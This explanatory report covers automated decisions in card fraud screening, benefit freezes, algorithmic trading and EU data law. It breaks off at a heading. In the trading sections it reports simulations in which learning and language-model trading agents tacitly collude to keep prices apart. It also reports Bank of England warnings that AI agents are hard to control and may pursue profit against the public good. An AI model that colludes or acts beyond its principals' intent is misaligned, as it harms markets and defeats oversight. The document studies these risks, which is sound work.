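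A customer can pass the check and still be defrauded. In a common scam, a caller claims to be from the bank's fraud department and persuades her to approve a payment or read out her one-time code. French losses on card payments with strong authentication came to €140 million in 2025. The European Banking Authority, or EBA (2025), and the European Central Bank found that the check still works against the kinds of fraud it was meant to stop, but that fraudsters are increasingly manipulating customers and other measures are needed to prevent this.

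### Mistakes that leave no trace

If the software approves a fraudulent payment, the cardholder may spot it on her statement and request a chargeback, a reversal of the payment. This often takes days, and *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) notes that some customers rarely read their statements. If the software declines a good payment, there is no charge to dispute. The customer in Lyon might use another card, buy her bicycle elsewhere or give up. A thief would also go away, so the bank's records look the same in both cases, with one declined payment and no complaint.

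A bank can make a poor screening system look excellent by assuming that every block was correct unless the customer rings. Suppose it blocks 5,795 payments, 4,995 of them good, and 300 of the customers whose good payments were blocked ring the bank. It will conclude that 5,495 blocks, or 95%, were right, when the true share is 14%.

The same gap affects the next version of the model. Developers train it on past payments labelled as fraudulent or legitimate, but declined payments often have no reliable label. If they label all declined payments as fraud, the new model will learn to decline more payments like them. If they leave those payments out, the model will have few examples of the honest customers it is most likely to block. *A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods* points out that customers sometimes request chargebacks for reasons other than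 fraud, so using chargebacks as labels also introduces errors.

An identity check helps here too, since a customer who passes it was probably flagged by mistake. For outright refusals, the bank can approve a small random sample of the payments it would otherwise decline and wait for disputes. In the example, a 1% sample would contain about 58 payments, including about 8 fraudulent ones. At £158 each, the fraudulent payments would cost the bank roughly £1,300, and even this small sample would be enough to show that most of the blocks were wrong.

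Deng tested how far random checks can justify automatic decisions, using public datasets in which the true status of each transaction was known. The simulation revealed the true status of a random sample after a delay. Software could then act alone only where the sample showed, with high confidence, that its error rate was below a set limit. In two payment datasets, the evidence supported automatic approval of 84% and 67% of transactions on average, but never automatic blocking. The evidence supported automatic blocking only in a dataset of blockchain transactions, which had a higher share of illicit cases.

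The blocking rule allowed no more than 5% of blocked transactions to be legitimate, far below the 86% in the worked example. To show with 95% confidence that a single threshold meets this limit, an operator needs 59 checked blocks without a mistake, according to Deng's formula for the best case. Testing many thresholds at once requires more.

Evidence is less useful when it arrives late. In the blockchain dataset, with checks on 20% of transactions, the share that software could handle alone fell from 75% when results were immediate to 42% when they came seven periods late. Deng also proves that past records alone can't establish how accurate the software is today. The same records could exist whether all of today's automatic actions are right or all are wrong, so the operator has to assume some limit on how fast fraud changes. No such assumption stays safe for long, because criminals change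 their methods to get past the screening.

### Frozen accounts and stopped benefits

A customer whose card payment fails may have another card, but if her bank freezes her account, she may be unable to pay for anything. Freezes often start with a rule or model that detects patterns over days or weeks rather than checking a single payment. OSMP describes a typical rule for detecting "mule" accounts, which criminals use to pass on stolen money. The rule flags a recently opened account that receives money from several sources in a short time, followed by several cash withdrawals. A student who has just opened an account, collects rent from three flatmates and pays the landlord in cash could fit that description.

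The software restricts the account, and staff then examine it, ask the customer for documents, and release or close it. This can take days or months, and secrecy rules on money laundering may prevent the bank from telling the customer why the account was restricted. The customer will complain, so in principle the bank is more likely to find its mistake than when it wrongly declines a payment.

At Bank of America, the software also handled the complaints. In 2020, the bank provided prepaid cards for unemployment benefits in 12 US states. If a cardholder reported a transaction she had not made, the bank had to investigate. At first, staff could compare the transaction's location with where she lived, look at cash machine footage or contact her, according to the *Consent Order* (2022), the bank's settlement with the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB).

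After reports of unauthorised transactions surged that summer, the bank introduced an automated fraud filter with three indicators. If a report met any of them, the bank concluded that no unauthorised transaction had occurred and froze the account. If a woman reported a theft of $200, the bank could refuse to repay it and also cut off her access to the rest of her benefits. The filter used fixed rules; the CFPB's *Federal regulators fine Bank of America $225 million over botched disbursement* calls it "a simple set of flags".

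The regulator found that between September 2020 and June 2021, the bank relied on the filter alone to reject about 188,000 reports from people whose claims it had wrongly denied. Some cardholders went months without their benefits, and some faced eviction or lost their cars. The bank settled without admitting or denying the findings. Before the launch, its staff had written that establishing fraud would require a detailed review of each account, and that the volume made this unmanageable.

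How customers get a freeze lifted can matter as much as the filter that causes it. Californians generally had to prove their identity again through the state's employment agency, which in August 2020 was answering and resolving 1% of incoming calls. In March 2021, the bank began to block cards instead of freezing accounts, and cardholders could prove their identity to the bank itself. The filter kept making the same mistakes until June, but customers could reverse the resulting blocks more easily, much as an identity check allows a flagged payment to go through.

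In December 2023, the regulator alleged that a second bank, based in Minneapolis, had wrongly frozen the accounts of tens of thousands of people on unemployment benefits after widening its criteria for a freeze in the summer of 2020. This bank also neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to JD Supra's *CFPB Orders National Bank to Pay Nearly $21 Million For Alleged Misconduct*.

A benefits agency can also stop the money before it reaches any account. Typically, its software compares the claim with other records, such as employers' wage reports. If they don't match, it sends the claimant a letter asking for evidence and suspends the payments until staff accept her reply. Suppose an employer reports a former worker's final holiday pay a month late. A rule that flags wages reported during a period of unemployment will flag her claim, although she has told the agency the truth.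 She misses her rent while the letter is in the post, and she can't switch to another agency as she might switch cards. Such matches can go wrong for thousands of people at once, as they did with Michigan's MiDAS system and the UK's child benefit suspensions.

### What the published figures count

Published statistics cover fraud in much more detail than false positives. UK Finance reports that its members prevented £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud in 2025, or 70p of every £1 that criminals attempted to take. Card fraud accounted for £1.33 billion of the amount prevented, while card fraud losses were £594.9 million.

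The figure for fraud losses is more reliable than the figure for prevented fraud, because losses come from confirmed cases. If a bank counted every suspicious payment it declined as an attempted fraud, its false positives would raise the amount it claimed to have prevented. A thief who tried the same £500 purchase four times could also add £2,000 to the total.

OSMP reports that fraud on French cards fell by 8.6% in 2025 to €475 million, or 0.047% of transaction value, the lowest rate on record. Across the European Economic Area, fraud on all kinds of payment rose from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024, according to the EBA. All of these figures exclude legitimate payments that banks declined, so a bank could improve them by lowering its thresholds for blocking payments and refusing more honest customers.

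Researchers sometimes quote estimates of false positives that are old and hard to interpret. *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction* (2017) cites a 2015 industry report in which false positive rates were as high as 10–15% and only one in five flagged transactions was fraudulent. If the first figure meant that systems flagged at least 10% of all good payments, more than 2% of all payments would have to be fraudulent for the second to hold, which is around 70 times the French rate of card fraud. The two figures probably measure different things, and neither is a guide to current systems.

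Banks in the UK ended 453,230 customer relationships over financial crime in 2024/25, up from 408,218 the year before and 45,091 in 2016/17, according to the Financial Conduct Authority's *Information on annual financial crime data return* (2026). Inactivity and concern about financial crime were by far the most common reasons for refusing, suspending or closing an account, the regulator found in its *UK payment accounts access closures update*.

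The tenfold rise could reflect more crime, stricter banks or more mistakes. The count includes every case in which financial crime was the main reason for ending the relationship, whether software or staff made the decision and whether or not the suspicion was correct. No one can calculate what share of all closures these cases represent, because the FCA does not routinely collect the total number of accounts banks close.

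## How trading algorithms act before anyone can look

Software makes one decision about a card payment, but a single instruction to sell shares can lead to thousands of automated decisions, because software divides it into small orders and keeps adjusting them as prices move. People approve the instruction and set limits on how the software carries it out, but they see the orders only as totals on a screen.

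### From the instruction to the trade

A hypothetical pension fund wants to sell 500,000 shares priced at about €40. Its trader enters a parent order for the whole quantity, picks an execution algorithm and tells it to finish by the close without selling below €39. If she offered all the shares at once, buyers would lower their prices, so the algorithm sells them through the day in small child orders.

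Most execution algorithms rely mainly on fixed rules. One kind spreads a sale evenly over time, while another sells a set percentage of the market's trading volume. A learned model may forecast volume or the next small price movement, and rules then turn the forecast into orders.

Each child order goes through the broker's pre-trade checks to a router, software that picks an exchange by comparing prices, fees and the chance of finding a buyer. The exchange matches the order with a buy order if it can and sends back an execution report. The algorithm subtracts the shares sold from the number left to sell and works out the next order.

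If each child order is for 250 shares, the fund's sale takes 2,000 child orders, or about one every 15 seconds over a European trading day. A person could approve those if she did nothing else. But if the algorithm changes each order's price ten times before the order trades, she would have to make a decision about every 1.5 seconds, and a trading desk may have dozens of parent orders running at once.

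Human approval is impossible for market makers, firms that continuously post prices at which they will buy and sell. They have no parent order to approve, only a strategy, and a person takes about a quarter of a second to react to a signal. In that time, 25,000 of the ten-microsecond races could run one after another.

The pension fund's trader approves the parent order before trading starts, but can only stop the child orders once the algorithm has begun splitting the parent order into them. A market maker's staff approve only the strategy and its limits in advance.

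### Limits that apply before an order leaves

Pre-trade limits are fixed rules, even when a learned model chooses the trades. For the pension fund's sale, a broker might set them like this:

| Limit | Invented setting | A mistake it stops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distance from the last price | 3% | An order to sell at €4 instead of €40 |
| Value of one order | €100,000 | Two extra zeros in the quantity |
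| Orders per second | 50 | A loop that floods the exchange |
| Executions before the strategy switches off | 2,500 | An algorithm that fails to register that it has finished |
| Customer's total for the day | €25 million | A long series of orders that each look normal |

The first two limits apply to each order separately, so a faulty algorithm can stay within both while sending the same €10,000 order again and again. Knight Capital, a US broker, lost more than $460 million in 2012 through a large number of unintended orders. Limits on totals protect against such repetition, but only if the software counts each order as soon as it is sent. If it waits for the execution report, hundreds more orders can go out before the report arrives.

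A limit may be a hard block, which staff cannot override, or a soft block, which they can. Soft blocks let staff send unusual orders that they intend, but a hurried trader can also click past the warning, as happened at Citigroup in 2022.

### What the US and EU rules require

In the United States, the Market Access Rule, or Rule 15c3-5, covers brokers that have direct access to an exchange or give it to customers. Before the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted it in November 2010, some brokers let customers send orders under the broker's name without checking them, a practice known as naked access. The rule requires brokers to keep direct and exclusive control of the checks on orders, with a narrow exception for customers that are brokers themselves. A trading firm therefore can't replace the broker's checks with its own to save a few microseconds.

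The EU technical standard RTS 6 sets out what investment firms must do if they trade by algorithm, and has applied since January 2018. ESMA's 2026 briefing is guidance for the national authorities that supervise those firms.

| | US Rule 15c3-5 | EU RTS 6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who must comply | Brokers with market access, for orders from software and people alike | Investment firms that trade by algorithm |
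| Limits on single orders | Price and size, plus a check for duplicates | Price, value and volume |
| Limits on totals | Credit or capital, for each customer and for the broker | Market and credit risk, number of messages, repeated executions |
| Monitoring | Surveillance staff get execution reports immediately | Real-time monitoring by the trader in charge and by independent risk staff, with alerts within five seconds of the event |
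| Kill switch | Not named in the rule | Required, and able to cancel any or all unexecuted orders at any or all venues |
| Yearly duty | A review, and certification by the chief executive | A self-assessment and a validation report |

Neither text specifies the limits. The US rule requires "appropriate" thresholds, so a broker could technically have every required control and set each threshold too high to stop anything. RTS 6 is stricter about overrides. Staff may release a blocked order only temporarily and in exceptional circumstances, after the risk function has verified it and a designated person has authorised it.

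Britain kept RTS 6 as domestic law when it left the EU. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 provides for such inherited legislation to be repealed and replaced by regulators' own rules. A firm that trades in both London and Paris therefore has to follow two versions of the same original text, which may diverge.

### Five seconds of unwatched trading

Firms' staff monitor positions, losses and message counts rather than single orders. The five-second standard ensures that they are alerted to a problem quickly, but an algorithm can make many trades in that time. If a faulty algorithm buys €10,000 of shares 50 times a second, or €500,000 a second, it will have bought €2.5 million by the time the alert appears. If staff stop it two minutes after the fault began, it will have bought €60 million. The daily limit in the table above would have stopped it after 50 seconds, at €25 million,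 even if nobody had noticed the fault.

A kill switch leaves the firm still holding the €25 million of shares, and selling them in a hurry may cost more than the original fault. A firm therefore has to decide in advance whether its algorithms may still place orders that reduce a position after someone pulls the switch.

### Price bands, halts and cancelled trades

An exchange can see orders from every firm, so its controls can catch a problem that no single firm's limits would reveal. US exchanges use price bands called Limit Up-Limit Down. For most of the day, shares in large companies can't trade more than 5% above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. If the best quote stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. The whole market halts for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% from the previous close, and again if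 the fall reaches 13%. If it reaches 20%, the market closes for the day. The 7% rule halted trading four times in March 2020.

A halt gives people time to check whether a price reflects news or a malfunction, and it lets buyers return. It can also disrupt the pricing of other securities. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds. Traders who keep a fund's price in line with the shares it holds could not do so while some of those shares were halted, and several funds fell much further than their holdings.

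As a last layer of control, exchanges can cancel trades made at clearly erroneous prices. For a single share worth more than $50, the usual US threshold was a price 3% away from the reference price, with wider margins for cheaper shares and for events affecting many shares at once. Cancelling a trade also affects someone who did nothing wrong. Suppose a trader buys a share at a price that is far too low and sells it a minute later at a normal one. If the exchange cancels only the purchase, he has sold a share he doesn't own and has to buy it back at the current price.

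### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour on the afternoon of 6 May 2010. The staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission reconstructed the events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

Worries about European government debt had already pushed the market down. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, futures on the S&P 500 worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it held. Its algorithm aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, without regard to price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes. An earlier sale of as many contracts had taken the company more than five hours, using manual trading as well as algorithms that took account of price.

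The 9% setting rested on the assumption that high volume meant plenty of buyers. If the market trades 10,000 contracts in a minute, the algorithm sells 900. If fast traders then pass the same contracts back and forth, volume might rise to 50,000, and the algorithm would sell 4,500 in the next minute even though nobody new wanted to own them.

High-frequency firms first bought some of the E-Mini contracts, then sold to reduce their positions. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total volume, while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. Buy orders shrank to about $58 million, less than 1% of that morning's level, and the price fell 1.7% in about 15 seconds.

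At 2:45:28, an automatic control at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, some buyers returned, and the price began to recover.

The trouble had meanwhile spread to individual shares. Many firms' systems stopped trading automatically when prices moved too far, so that staff could check the data and the firm's risk. Pausing was a sensible precaution for each firm, but so many paused at once that few real buyers were left. Some orders were then filled at stub quotes, prices such as one cent or $100,000 that market makers posted to satisfy a duty to quote and never expected to trade at. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 values. Many came from ordinary investors' orders. The exchanges cancelled all these trades that evening.

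They picked the 60% cut-off after the event, so an investor who had sold at 59% below the earlier price bore the loss. In September 2010, the SEC approved rules that fixed such percentages in advance. Regulators also banned stub quotes and introduced pauses for individual shares, which the price bands later replaced. The market-wide halt in force at the time required a fall of 10% and was not triggered.

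Pre-trade limits would probably not have helped, because the fund's child orders were small and priced near the market. People on the loop can fail to intervene even when they have time. In this case, thirteen minutes passed between the start of the sale and the lowest E-Mini price, long enough for a person to stop the algorithm, but it kept selling until about 2:51.

CME disputed the emphasis on the fund, saying that its sale made up 1.3% of the day's E-Mini volume and that more than half of it came as prices were rising. The official figures are consistent with the second point, since the algorithm had sold about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts by 2:45. In 2015, US prosecutors also charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, who later pleaded guilty to fraud and to spoofing, which is misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. The official report doesn't mention him.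 However much blame the fund and Sarao each deserve, the feedback between sellers, fast traders and automatic withdrawals could happen without any of their systems malfunctioning.

### Learning traders that keep prices apart

The fund's algorithm in 2010 followed a written rule, whereas a reinforcement learning algorithm tries actions, records the profit from each, and comes to prefer the most profitable ones.

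In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji simulated a market in which several such learners trade with each other, each knowing something about an asset's value. Each can profit by trading heavily, but heavy trading moves the price towards the true value and shrinks the profit for all of them. The learners settled on trading cautiously and earned more than they would have by competing, although they could not communicate and had not been told to cooperate.

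The researchers found two routes to this result. When there was little random trading, a learner could infer from the price that another had traded heavily. The learners came to respond by trading heavily themselves, which made deviating from cautious trading unprofitable. When there was a lot of random trading, the cause was a flaw in learning. A learner that tried heavy trading and lost money by bad luck rated it poorly and stopped trying it. All the learners had this bias, so they all became cautious.

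A regulator would need a different remedy for each case. In the first, it might look for retaliation after one firm trades aggressively. The second involves no retaliation, so the remedy would be to make the learners explore more. Competition law is difficult to apply to either case because it generally depends on finding an agreement or some contact between firms.

Collusion is harder in real markets than in these simulations, because real markets have many traders using different methods, new firms can enter, and conditions change before a slow learner settles. Calvano and colleagues (2020) simulated shops setting prices, and the learners needed hundreds of thousands of rounds on average to settle. Language models may need far fewer, because they start with general knowledge of how markets work. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* that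 pricing agents built on such models quickly reached high prices in a simulation.

The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from a study by Assad and colleagues of German petrol stations that appeared to have adopted pricing software. Where two or three stations competed, margins rose only if all of them had adopted it. Petrol stations have few rivals and can see each other's prices, so the closest parallel in trading would be a thinly traded bond with two or three market makers, rather than a large company's shares.

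### Jonathan Hall's warnings

Jonathan Hall, a former investment banker, sits on the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the financial system as a whole. His *Monsters in the deep?* (2024) examines what "deep trading agents", trading algorithms built on neural networks, might do to markets. According to the news service FIN, the two main risks he saw were that the market could become brittle and highly correlated, and that the agents' incentives could diverge from the public good. He drew on two standard examples from AI research, which Regulation Tomorrow (2024) names. One is an image model that labels a panda a gibbon after a change too slight for people to notice. The other is an imagined machine that turns everything into paperclips because making them is its only goal. In trading, the first corresponds to a model that misreads slightly unusual data,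 and the second to one that maximises profit by any means its goal doesn't exclude.

In October 2025, Hall told a parliamentary committee that AI in finance did not yet pose a systemic risk but needed constant vigilance (Gerace, 2025, *AI in finance not a systemic risk yet but needs monitoring*). On 11 November 2026, he gave a speech titled "Principals and Agents", which the Bank of England lists as part of a workshop on quantitative finance. He warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of buyers and sellers that markets rely on (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

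The evidence for these dangers is uneven. Fixed-rule software has already increased volatility and reduced liquidity, as in 2010, when it amplified a fall and withdrew from the market. Learned systems might make such episodes more frequent or more severe if many firms build agents on the same few models and the agents respond alike to the same news. They might also respond more flexibly than a rule that sells 9% of volume at any price. The evidence for collusion among learning traders comes mainly from simulations.

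Two weeks after the speech, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) noted that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control AI agents, both individually and when they interact. This referred to AI agents in general, not only those that trade. The committee still considers their use in systemically important functions limited, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). It also recognises that agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments even if each works as intended.

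Business Quarter also reports an October 2026 survey of financial firms by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority:

| What the firm's agents do | Share of firms |
| --- | --- |
| Support decisions that people control | 80% |
| Act within defined restrictions | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy | 22% |
| Act with broad autonomy | 2% |

The 22% figure is not the share of firms with autonomous traders, because a firm can appear in several rows and the survey covers all kinds of financial business, so an agent that answers customers' emails could count. To study trading directly, the Bank is working with the Bank for International Settlements on Project Logos, which places AI agents in simulated markets as portfolio managers. Researchers can use simulations to find unstable combinations of agents before anyone puts them into a real market, but the results depend on how closely the other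 simulated traders resemble real ones.

Language models are too slow for the microsecond races, but they can take over the pension fund trader's job of choosing what to buy or sell and how much, leaving the rest to conventional algorithms. No person then approves even the parent order. FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach* reports that Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, has called it unrealistic to have a human in the loop for every agent action.

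### Agents in ordinary investors' accounts

Private investors can hand over the same decision. In 2025, the US broker Alpaca released a connector that lets an AI assistant read a customer's account and turn her typed, ordinary-language instructions into orders for shares, options and cryptocurrencies. She can try it first with simulated money. Zerodha, a large Indian broker, also released a connector that year, whose hosted version let the assistant read the portfolio but not place orders.

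One setting in the assistant can determine whether the customer approves orders before they are placed. Many assistants ask for permission each time they use a connected tool, but also let the user turn these requests off. If she does, she has a notify-only system and may learn of a trade from the broker's confirmation. The broker might not be able to tell which setting she uses, since the order looks the same either way.

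US brokers must put an agent's orders through the same market access checks as any others. These checks protect the broker and the market from orders that are too large or badly priced, but they don't test whether a trade is wise for the customer. If an agent misreads a company's results and puts all of a customer's $5,000 into its shares, the order still passes because it is small, correctly priced and fully funded.

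She can set her own limit by giving the agent a separate account with only the money she is prepared to lose. This works for shares she pays for in full, but not if the account allows borrowing or the sale of certain options, because losses can then exceed the balance. Business Quarter reports that some financial institutions have restricted outside agents' access to customer accounts. If customers responded by giving agents their passwords, the institutions would find it harder to distinguish the agents' orders from the customers' own.

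## Choosing which decisions may take effect without review

An investor who gives an AI agent a separate account with $5,000 has decided that it may lose up to $5,000 without asking her. Tax offices, banks and trading firms also have to decide what their systems may do without review, but usually with other people's money at stake. They need to decide this for each type of decision, because one system can make several. The software that pays a refund may also add a late-filing charge, and a bank that screens payments may also freeze accounts.

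### Six tests

An operator can ask six questions about each type of decision. One concerns discretion, an authority's legal freedom to choose between outcomes, such as imposing a surcharge or not.

| Test | Routine tax refund | Penalty for tax fraud | Card decline | Large share order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can software check the facts? | Mostly, against data from employers and insurers | Not whether the taxpayer meant to deceive | Not who is holding the card, though it can ask | Price and size, but not whether the trader meant it |
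| Does the law leave discretion? | No | Often, over the amount or whether to impose it | No; the bank acts under a contract and payment law | No; the firm chooses within its limits |
| How large is the harm of one error? | Usually hundreds of euros | Thousands of euros and a damaged reputation | Usually small | Up to hundreds of thousands of euros |
| How fast does the harm grow? | Slowly | Over weeks, as collection begins | Little, unless the card stays blocked | Within seconds |
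| Can the operator reverse it? | Yes | The payment, but not a lost job or licence | The block, but not the missed purchase | Rarely |
| Will the affected person notice and object? | If the refund is too small | If the letter arrives and she can argue her case | She notices but may not complain | The counterparty may have gained from the mistake |

The refund is a good candidate for a notify-only decision. It is weakest on the last test, because a taxpayer who receives €400 too much has no reason to object. Complaints will therefore reveal only the errors that cost taxpayers money, so the tax office needs random checks to find the others.

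The fraud penalty does badly on almost every test. Software can establish that a return left out €10,000 of income, but it cannot easily establish whether the taxpayer forgot an old account or hid it. An official may also find this hard to judge, but can ask the taxpayer and weigh the answer. The software can still assess the missing tax and leave the penalty to the official.

A card decline also depends on a fact the bank can't check itself, whether the cardholder is making the purchase, and in this case nobody has time to investigate. With an identity check, the bank can ask the one person who knows. Freezing the whole account is a different type of decision. It does more harm, and the harm grows faster, so an operator shouldn't let freezes take effect without review just because single declines do.

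For the share order, it makes most sense to require approval of the parent order. A colleague can ask the trader whether she meant to sell 500,000 shares, while the child orders it is split into run automatically within limits.

Wrongly granting something can also have different consequences from wrongly refusing it. If software wrongly approves a benefit claim, the agency loses money it may recover, whereas a wrong refusal can leave the claimant unable to pay rent. An agency could let software approve claims without review and send every proposed refusal to an official. Deng's simulations of payment screening supported a similar split, with enough evidence for automatic approval but not for automatic blocking.

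### When a review is worth its cost

Where the law allows either arrangement, a simple rule can help. Reviewing a type of decision before it takes effect pays when

q × s × H > c + w

where q is the share of decisions that are wrong, s is the share of those that a reviewer catches, H is the harm of an error left to later correction, c is the cost of a review and w is the harm of the delay.

Among 1,000 small refunds with an error rate (q) of 1%, ten are wrong. If a reviewer catches 50% of the errors (s) and each error does €300 of harm (H), review prevents €1,500 of harm, or €1.50 per case. If an official's time costs €45 an hour, that pays for at most two minutes per case, even if the delay does no harm. For 1,000 fraud penalties with q at 5%, s still at 50% and H at €8,000, a reviewer catches 25 of the 50 errors and prevents €200,000 of harm, or €200 per case, which is enough to pay for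 more than four hours of review.

H is the hardest of these to estimate because it depends on what happens after the mistake. Suppose a taxpayer gets a bill that is €2,000 too high. If she objects and the office cancels it, she may have lost €100 in time and bank charges. If she never objects, she loses the full €2,000. If 40% of people in her position never object, the average harm is €860. A clearer notice that cut this share to 10% would reduce the average to €290, and might do more good than adding a reviewer.

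The operator also has to decide whose losses count, and the sensible choice for H is the loss to the person the mistake falls on. Adding up everyone's gains and losses would make almost any wrongful bill look harmless. If a taxpayer is overcharged €2,000, for example, the treasury gains €2,000, so the total might include only the wasted time.

The catch rate, s, matters as much as the other two factors. At 25%, reviewing a fraud penalty would be worth €100 instead of €200. Measured catch rates vary widely with workload and what the reviewer can see.

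A risk filter improves the result by concentrating reviews where errors are common. Suppose a tax office handles 100,000 returns, of which 1,000 are wrong, and the filter selects 10,000 returns that contain 600 of the errors. With s and H as in the refund example, a review is worth €9 for a selected return and about €0.67 for any other. If review and delay together cost €8 per return, reviewing only the selected returns gains €10,000, while reviewing all 100,000 loses €650,000.

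The stakes can differ greatly within one task, as the share order shows. Suppose one parent order in 1,000 contains a mistake that would cost €500,000, and a colleague who must approve each order catches half of these mistakes. Approval is then worth €250 per order. If one €10,000 child order in 10,000 contains a mistake that would cost €100, and the colleague again catches half, approval is worth half a cent per order.

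The formula has no term for correct decisions that a review turns into wrong ones. An operator should subtract that harm, for human reviewers as well as for identity checks. In the earlier example of card declines, 86% of the flagged payments were legitimate, so declining them all gives a q of 86%. Even with q that high, having an analyst look at the payment prevents no harm if customers walk away while they wait. An identity check that 95% of honest customers pass does help. If a wrong decline costs the customer and the shop £8 together, the check prevents about £6.50 of harm per flagged payment, but it also lets through some fraud that the bank would have blocked, which costs about £2.20 per flagged payment.

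### What the rule leaves out

Very different patterns of error can have the same average rate. Suppose a tax office issues 1,000 assessments a day and 1% are wrong over time. There may be ten scattered mistakes a day, or a faulty update may spoil all 1,000 assessments on one day in every hundred. Under the rule, a review has the same value in both cases. But an official who checked five random assessments each morning before release would probably notice nothing unusual in the first case, and would stop the whole faulty batch in the second. A few reviews that fail the cost test individually can therefore be worth keeping as protection against mass errors.

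The average can also hide a group that fares much worse than the rest. If q is 0.5% for nine taxpayers in ten and 5.5% for the tenth, perhaps because she has several employers or a name that is often misspelled in databases, the overall rate is still 1%. With the refund figures, a review is worth €8.25 for her and €0.75 for each of the others. If a review costs €5 in all, an office that uses the average will review nobody, even though reviewing her case would be worth more than it costs.

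The same loss also harms some people more than others. If a €300 refund arrives two months late, one person may only be annoyed, while another can't pay the rent. The second person may also be less able to object, especially if she reads the language poorly or can't afford advice. Her H is higher for both reasons. An operator can set a higher H for such groups, but identifying them may require personal data it would be better off not collecting.

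Some people would reject this calculation for certain decisions, because it lets many people's small savings outweigh a serious wrong to one person. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes a European Commission method that avoids this kind of sum when assessing how AI affects fundamental rights. The method is intended for EU-funded researchers. Assessors grade likelihood and severity on four levels for each right separately. They use no numeric scores and don't average across rights, so a small effect on privacy can't lower the rating of a grave effect on access to a court. However, an operator can't use the method to work out how many officials to hire. A reasonable approach is to settle first which decisions people have a right to have made by a person, then apply the cost rule to the rest.

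### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

In the EU, that first step starts with Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. There are three exceptions:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or carrying out a contract with the person.
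- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards.
- The person has given explicit consent.

Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. If a law authorises the decision, that law must provide the safeguards. Decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records, face further restrictions.

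A German tax assessment has legal effects, but it falls under the second exception to Article 22 because the Fiscal Code authorises it. The taxpayer can request personal handling beforehand or object afterwards. Article 22 does not cover a trading firm's order to buy shares from another firm, because the article protects only natural persons.

A declined card payment is a less clear case. European data protection authorities consider whether a decision seriously affects someone's circumstances or choices, how long the effect lasts, and whether it excludes them from something important. Refusing one bicycle purchase probably falls short of that standard, but freezing the account that receives a person's unemployment benefit probably meets it.

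Adding a person takes a decision out of Article 22 only if that person has real influence over it. The authorities' guidelines require the person to consider the relevant data and to have the authority and competence to change the result. An official who clicks "approve" without reading the cases is a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, but the decisions would still count as solely automated under these guidelines.

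The Court of Justice of the EU considered a related way of avoiding the article in December 2023, in case C-634/21. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA about the logic behind the score, it replied that it only supplied scores and that its customers made the decisions.

The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract. The judges reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because the agency could say it had decided nothing and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated. The court also treated Article 22 as a general prohibition, which applies whether or not the affected person invokes it.

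The court's reasoning could extend to fraud screening, where one company also calculates a score and another acts on it. If a bank froze accounts whenever an outside firm's score passed 0.97, the firm itself might be making an automated decision under Article 22. This would go beyond the ruling, which concerned credit scores. The court also did not say how often a bank must depart from a score to show that it does not draw strongly on it. An operator that relies on nominal human approval should therefore record how often its staff overrule the software and why.

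### The EU's digital omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed to loosen Article 22 as part of its digital omnibus, a package of changes to EU data law. The main dispute is over the contract exception. On a strict reading, automation isn't "necessary" for a loan agreement if a bank employee could have made the decision instead. The Commission wanted to rule out that reading.

AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian employees in Brussels, objected that this would abandon the general ban. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) called the article one of the GDPR's strongest safeguards. By March 2026, the member states' first draft had removed the amendment, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

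The idea soon returned in a milder form. The April text kept a prohibition with limited exceptions, as the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) explains, and moved the point about contracts into a recital, a part of the preamble that guides interpretation. The June draft in the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) kept that recital. The recital would let a bank automate a decision for a contract even if a person could also have made it, but the bank would have to choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated methods. This would make the exception easier to use without adding a new one, and customers would keep their right to human intervention afterwards.

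Ambassadors agreed the member states' position on 21 October 2026, according to *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026). The European Parliament must settle its own position before negotiations can begin. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Parliament expects to do so in February. A draft from two of its committees largely preserves the safeguards on automated decisions that the civil liberties committee had proposed, according to *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (MLex, 2026). For now, the existing Article 22 applies, and an operator that relied on the looser reading would be taking a legal risk.

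### Britain reverses the default

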